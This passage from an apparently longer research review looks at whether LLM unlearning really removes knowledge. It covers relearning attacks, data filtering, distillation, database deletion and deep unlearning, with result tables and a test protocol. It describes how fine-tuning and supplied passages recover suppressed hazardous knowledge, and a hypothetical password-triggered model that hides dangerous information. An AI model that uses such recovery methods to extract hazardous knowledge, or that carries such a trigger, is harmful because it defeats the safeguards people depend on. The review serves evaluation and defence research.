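Such a control is rarely available for facts from pretraining. Deeb and Roger could make one for the birthdays because they had taught the model those facts themselves. For the other three sets, they relied on careful selection to keep the facts independent. Another partial check would be to add questions about invented events to both T and V, with a randomly chosen year marked as correct. Accuracy on the invented events in V should stay near 25%. If it rose, something in the questions would be revealing the answers. But this check would miss clues that help only with real events, such as general knowledge of the period.

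### Methods that hold up against the test

Others have since used Deeb and Roger's test to develop stronger unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, retraining on 80% of the target facts and testing on the rest. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, except in the first row.

| Model | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
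|---|---|---|---|
| Original, without retraining | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 57.0% | 69.0% | 64.0% |
| NPO | 57.1% | 66.7% | 63.4% |
| RMU | 54.6% | 49.8% | 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |

The older methods mostly failed again. After gradient ascent and retraining, the model scored five points higher on biology than the original model had without retraining. This is why the recovery rate should compare the unlearned model with an original that has had the same retraining.

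RMU's lower score on biology may reflect damage to the model rather than removal of the facts, because the model's accuracy on MMLU had dropped from 65.1% to 45.5%. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem when it tested relearning on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Models in which unlearning had mainly changed how they handled the target subject regained about 27 points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Models whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, but a model that can no longer answer questions properly will fail a recovery test even if its weights still contain the facts.

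The model in the last row of the table kept an MMLU accuracy of about 64% on all three sets, so collapse doesn't explain its result. Its unlearning method combines three techniques. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the feedforward layers so that they no longer point in their original directions. CIR filters common patterns out of each weight update. MCU, which the paper introduces, targets the minor components of hidden states, the directions in which they vary least.

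These scores are the average probability the model gives to the right option, rather than the share of questions it answers correctly. They are close to the 25% expected from guessing, but a low score can hide knowledge. A model that gave the right option a probability of 31.6% and each wrong option 22.8% on every question would score 31.6%, even though it always ranked the right option first. The held-out groups are also small, with about 41 questions on cybersecurity and 29 on biology.

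The paper argues that the scores are low because the minor components mostly carry information specific to each example. During retraining on T, each fact pushes the model in its own direction, and these pushes largely cancel out in the average, so retraining would not restore the facts in V. This explanation raises a further doubt, because the test would fail whether unlearning had destroyed the information about each fact or hidden each fact in its own way.

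The researchers also tried a more powerful attack, which uses the original model to restore the unlearned model's internal activations on T. Average scores on V stayed low, at 28.7% for cybersecurity and 28.0% for biology. But this attack also learns only from T, so it too can reveal hidden facts in V only if recovering the facts in T helps recover them. The researchers did not try hostile prompts or rounding the weights, which don't have this limitation.

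### Steps of a sound retraining test

A test that takes these problems into account would go as follows:

1. Choose facts that the original model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another. Remove duplicates, including different questions about the same fact.
2. Split the facts at random into three groups, and apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain on the first group, using the question format of the final test.
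4. Try several learning rates and training lengths, and check accuracy throughout, because Yoon and colleagues found that recovery can peak partway through. They also found that training a small add-on to the weights could recover more than training all of them, so try both.
5. Use the second group to choose the best settings and the third to measure the result. This avoids reporting a lucky score.
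6. Give the original model and a control model the same retraining, with the same search over settings.
7. Run the test on a model known to be hiding similar facts. If it recovers little there, a failure elsewhere means little too.
8. Check that the unlearned model can still answer questions on other subjects.
9. Score both multiple-choice and written answers, and report how far the unlearned model exceeds the control, with the uncertainty.

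The test works only for facts that are independent of one another. To find out whether a model has lost the ability to write code, a tester would have to retrain it on some coding tasks and test it on others. Deeb and Roger point out that such tasks overlap too much for the test to work, because practice on some teaches a model to do the rest.

Even for separate facts, a low score can't rule out that the model hides each one in a different part of its weights, because retraining on T would then undo the hiding only for T. Deeb and Roger's artificial model hid some people's birthdays and not others, but retraining still recovered the hidden ones, so the model probably hid them through a shared mechanism. Nobody has shown that the test can recover facts that are hidden independently.

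Roger's post describes another case, a model that gives dangerous information only when the prompt contains a secret password. If the developer had also found a way to make the model resist fine-tuning, a tester without the password might retrain it and fail to recover the information, even though anyone with the password could still get it. Roger doubts that any such method could resist a determined attacker with full access to the weights. Existing methods failed once people changed the learning rate or trained only a small add-on, but a tester who tried only one standard setting could have missed these failures.

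## When is knowledge really gone?

Palit and colleagues saw slow erosion, Zhang and colleagues call the later stage of instruction tuning actual forgetting, and Deeb and Roger could not recover the birthdays. Some doubt remains about whether the facts were really lost in these cases. A failed recovery is stronger evidence of absence when there are other reasons to think the fact is missing, such as signs that the weights had no room for it or that the model never saw it.

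### When the weights are full

*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that today's language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. A model with 6 million weights could then store 12 to 24 million bits. Zheng and colleagues' experiment has 67,200 possible birthdays, so storing one picked at random takes about 16 bits. The model could therefore store between 750,000 and 1.5 million birthdays if it stored nothing else.

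A limit like this can make some loss unavoidable. Suppose the facts Y₁ to Yₙ reveal nothing about one another, and the weights θ can hold at most C bits. Then

I(θ, Y₁) + … + I(θ, Yₙ) ≤ C

A model that is already at the limit can learn a new fact only by losing an equal amount of information about old ones. But the value of C is uncertain. Computers usually use 16 or more bits for each weight, so the 2 to 4 bits per weight that training achieves in practice is not a hard limit.

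Marek and colleagues tested the idea by teaching Spanish to small models pretrained on English web text. One model with 6 million weights had seen 20 tokens per weight in pretraining, and another had seen 17,000, or about 100 billion tokens in total. During the Spanish training, the researchers penalised any change in the model's predictions on text that it had generated beforehand:

L_total = L_Spanish + λ D(p_old ‖ p_new)

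Here p_old and p_new are the model's next-token probabilities before and after the change. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much they differ and is zero when they match. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and λ only changed the balance between the two. In a wider set of runs, every model reached a target level of Spanish with a weak penalty, but with severe forgetting. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target within 100 passes through the data.

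The penalty makes this better evidence of overwriting than an ordinary drop in accuracy would be. A model that had only stopped using its English could have reduced the penalty by using it again. The researchers also pretrained the small model on mixtures of English and Spanish, and it could not do well at both, so the conflict doesn't come only from learning Spanish second.

However, they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models knew particular facts, and they didn't try to recover what was lost. Most of the models had at most 46 million weights. The one much larger model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, learned a hardware description language with almost no loss on general tests when they applied the penalty. Such a model apparently has spare capacity, but without the penalty it might still overwrite facts that it could have kept.

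Overwriting is therefore most likely in small models with very long pretraining. According to Marek and colleagues, developers who want a model that is cheap to run sometimes train it on up to 60,000 tokens per weight, while 7 to 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute.

### Models that never saw the text

Testers rarely have a control model for facts from pretraining, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues came close to building one for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They pretrained several models, each with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them they filtered text on the subject out of the training data.

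Their filter flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main pretraining set. Another version used a small classifier to put harmless documents back during the last stage of pretraining. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

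Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions gives 46% accuracy, while random guessing gives 25%. Before measuring the effect, the researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text about the hazardous subjects. The gap between the filtered and unfiltered models lasted through 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred.

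Fine-tuning on harmless text is a more useful way to test whether knowledge is absent or suppressed. Training on encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the hidden states for hazardous text much as RMU does, so the model still had the knowledge. The same training did not raise the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subjects, because those models had never learned the material.

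Another result shows why retraining tests need such controls. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write false versions of the hazardous texts, expecting that training on them would reduce the filtered models' knowledge further. The training often raised the models' scores instead, and the researchers suspect that the false texts made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

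Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. The filtered models did well on a test of 1,000 questions when the researchers gave them passages containing the answers. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. Filtering also seems to do little against general tendencies such as writing toxic text, which do not depend on precise facts.

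A model that lacks the knowledge can still learn it later. The researchers point out that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. The main obstacle may be getting good training text.

### Copying only a model's behaviour

Filtering is only possible before pretraining. For a model that already has the knowledge, Lee, Foote and colleagues (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025) propose suppressing the knowledge first and then distilling the model. In distillation, a new network (the student) learns to give the same next-token probabilities as an existing one (the teacher), which here is the model with the suppressed knowledge.

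Researchers showed that two models can behave alike but differ in what they store. They pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on text in both languages, until the two models' outputs nearly matched. They gave the same training to a new network with random weights.

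The researchers then taught all three models Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The same thing happened in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Relearning speed is informative here because the English-only model provides a baseline.

The loss used in distillation depends only on the outputs. To lower it, the bilingual model merely had to keep its Korean from affecting its answers, and once the outputs matched, nothing pushed it to change the weights any further. The new network had no Korean to hide and could learn only from the teacher. For a student that starts from random weights, with S as its final weights, O as the teacher's outputs during distillation and Y as a fact that the training text doesn't give away,

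I(S, Y) ≤ I(O, Y)

The student can't know more about the fact than the teacher's outputs reveal, unless it starts from the old weights, which may already contain the fact.

But a model's output probabilities can still reveal a fact that it no longer gives as its answer. In the earlier toy example, the shift reduced Boston's probability to 9%, still far above Denver's 0.4%. A student model that copied these probabilities exactly would also rank Boston first among the old cities, so the same correction would recover the fact from the student.

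The protection from distillation therefore depends on the unlearning method used before it. In arithmetic, Lee and colleagues had the most success with a method that trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all possible tokens, which leaves the distilled model no ranking of tokens to copy. Distillation after RMU gave weaker protection, though still more than RMU alone. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the RMU model they started from, which had kept less of the wanted arithmetic and more of the unwanted.

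Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one only partly before distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ is the suppressed model's weights, N is random noise, β sets the scale of the noise, and α sets how far to move from the old weights. More damage made the unwanted skills harder to relearn but also required more training to restore the wanted ones. At its strongest setting, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data and used 60–80% of the computation of retraining, which is still far more than ordinary unlearning uses.

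The evidence is weaker for a real pretrained model. To remove knowledge of the hazardous subjects in WMDP from Gemma 2 2B, Lee and colleagues set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which multiplies every weight by 0.75. This step removes no information, since dividing by 0.75 reverses it, so any removal has to come from the training that follows. The method slowed relearning, but it lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think the distillation was too short, as it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

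### Keeping facts in a database

Another approach is to keep facts out of the weights from the start. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025) describes models that learn during pretraining to look facts up in a database. The database has 54.6 million entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Geri Halliwell – Famous For – Spice Girls". Developers can delete an entry and check that it is gone, but the weights might still contain the fact.

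In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) examined one such model, which has 382 million weights. They asked it the same questions with the full database, with the relevant entries deleted, and with those entries deleted and lookups switched off. In the last condition, where a correct answer had to come from the weights or from a guess, the model answered correctly in only 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times.

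This suggests that the weights contain few of the deleted facts. But the model learned to rely on lookups and receives "unknown" when they are off, so it may fail because it has not learned to answer from memory, which would be another form of suppression. The audit also used only prompts and recorded only the model's top answer. A stronger test would train the model to answer some questions without lookups and then test it on others.

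More answers remained correct when lookups stayed on. Raeesi and Roed compared the original database with small ones they built. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Database | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | about 46% | 0.7% |
| One plain entry per fact | about 33% | 3.7% |
| The same facts under other names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Plain entries and similar ones with different answers | about 46% | 7.2% |
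| Plain entries and others leading to the same answer | about 33% | 13.6% |

In one case, researchers deleted a system's entry for the capital of the United States, but another entry still gave Washington, D.C. as the seat of the country's government. The system found that entry and answered correctly. It is set to return the closest remaining entry when nothing matches well, which may make such recoveries more common. To delete a fact completely, a developer also has to find the other entries that lead to it.

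### Facts that can be worked out again

The same problem arises in the weights, where nobody can list the stored facts. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) uses an invented family as its main example. After unlearning, a model no longer outputs that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child, but it still outputs that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband. Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can infer the missing one, ignoring the possibility that Wyatt is Camila's stepchild. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the weights still contain information about the missing fact.

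Wu and colleagues use *deep unlearning* to mean removing enough facts to prevent this. Let K be the facts the model knew, U the facts it has lost, and R a set of rules, such as the one that links a husband's child to his wife. Let Ω be everything that follows from the remaining facts. The model has deeply unlearned fact k when

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

There is often more than one way to achieve this. In the example, the model could lose the target fact along with either the fact of the marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is. A set of facts is minimal if removing all of it is enough but removing only part of it is not.

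To score an unlearning method, the researchers find the minimal set it comes closest to removing. *Recall* is the share of that set the model has lost, and *accuracy* is the share of all other facts it has kept. If the model loses 8 of the set's 10 facts, recall is 0.8. But by the definition of a minimal set, the target can still be deduced if the model loses only those 8.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on 700 facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules for family relationships, and tried to remove 55 of the facts one at a time. Removing one fact could require removing more than ten, because a model could deduce it from the others. The researchers measured recall, the share of the necessary facts removed, and accuracy, the share of other facts kept. On average, none of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both. With recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 77%, from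 gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B.

Strict rules don't cover every way of working out a fact. In an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), unlearning removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but leaves the facts that it has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The remaining facts make the answer easy to guess, though they don't prove it, because impacts also form craters. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) lists six routes to a forgotten fact, such as using another name for the same thing or ruling out the alternatives.

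Removing every supporting fact can do a lot of damage. In *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the least damaging set of facts to remove that still breaks every known route to the target fact. They count removing a fact as more damaging if the model is more confident of it. Suppose a model can work out that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from either their shared father or their shared mother. The numbers below are invented.

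| Supporting fact | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.8 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.95 |

Each route needs both of its facts, so removing one fact from each is enough. Removing the facts naming Ginny's father and Ron's mother has the lowest penalty, 1.5. Removing all four facts would have a penalty of 3.35.

The researchers tested this on 100 facts about Harry Potter characters for each of two recent models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B. They scored each route using its weakest fact. If the model's confidence in that fact falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.8, or 0.75. If the model gets any fact on the route wrong, the score is 1. They also measured how many answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. The table shows the results for NPO with a retain term.

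| Model | Facts targeted | Routes weakened | Neighbouring answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | target only | 0.56 | 95% |
| Qwen | target and all supporting facts found | 0.95 | 61% |
| Qwen | target and cheapest set | 0.88 | 89% |
| Gemma | target only | 0.39 | 93% |
| Gemma | target and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| Gemma | target and cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% |

The set of facts that took the least effort to remove worked well for Qwen but left many routes open in Gemma. A high score for weakened routes can also come from damage to the model. When the researchers used gradient ascent to remove all the supporting facts from Gemma, it got a perfect score of 1 for weakened routes, but none of its neighbouring answers stayed the same and its score on a reasoning test fell to zero.

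The method can break only the routes it finds. The search found 1,376 valid routes in Gemma, while a search of a reference map built from the books found 2,794. For Qwen, the average score across methods fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with 200.

Wang and colleagues did not try to recover the supporting facts by retraining. They used unlearning methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, so retraining might bring those facts back and make the target fact deducible again.
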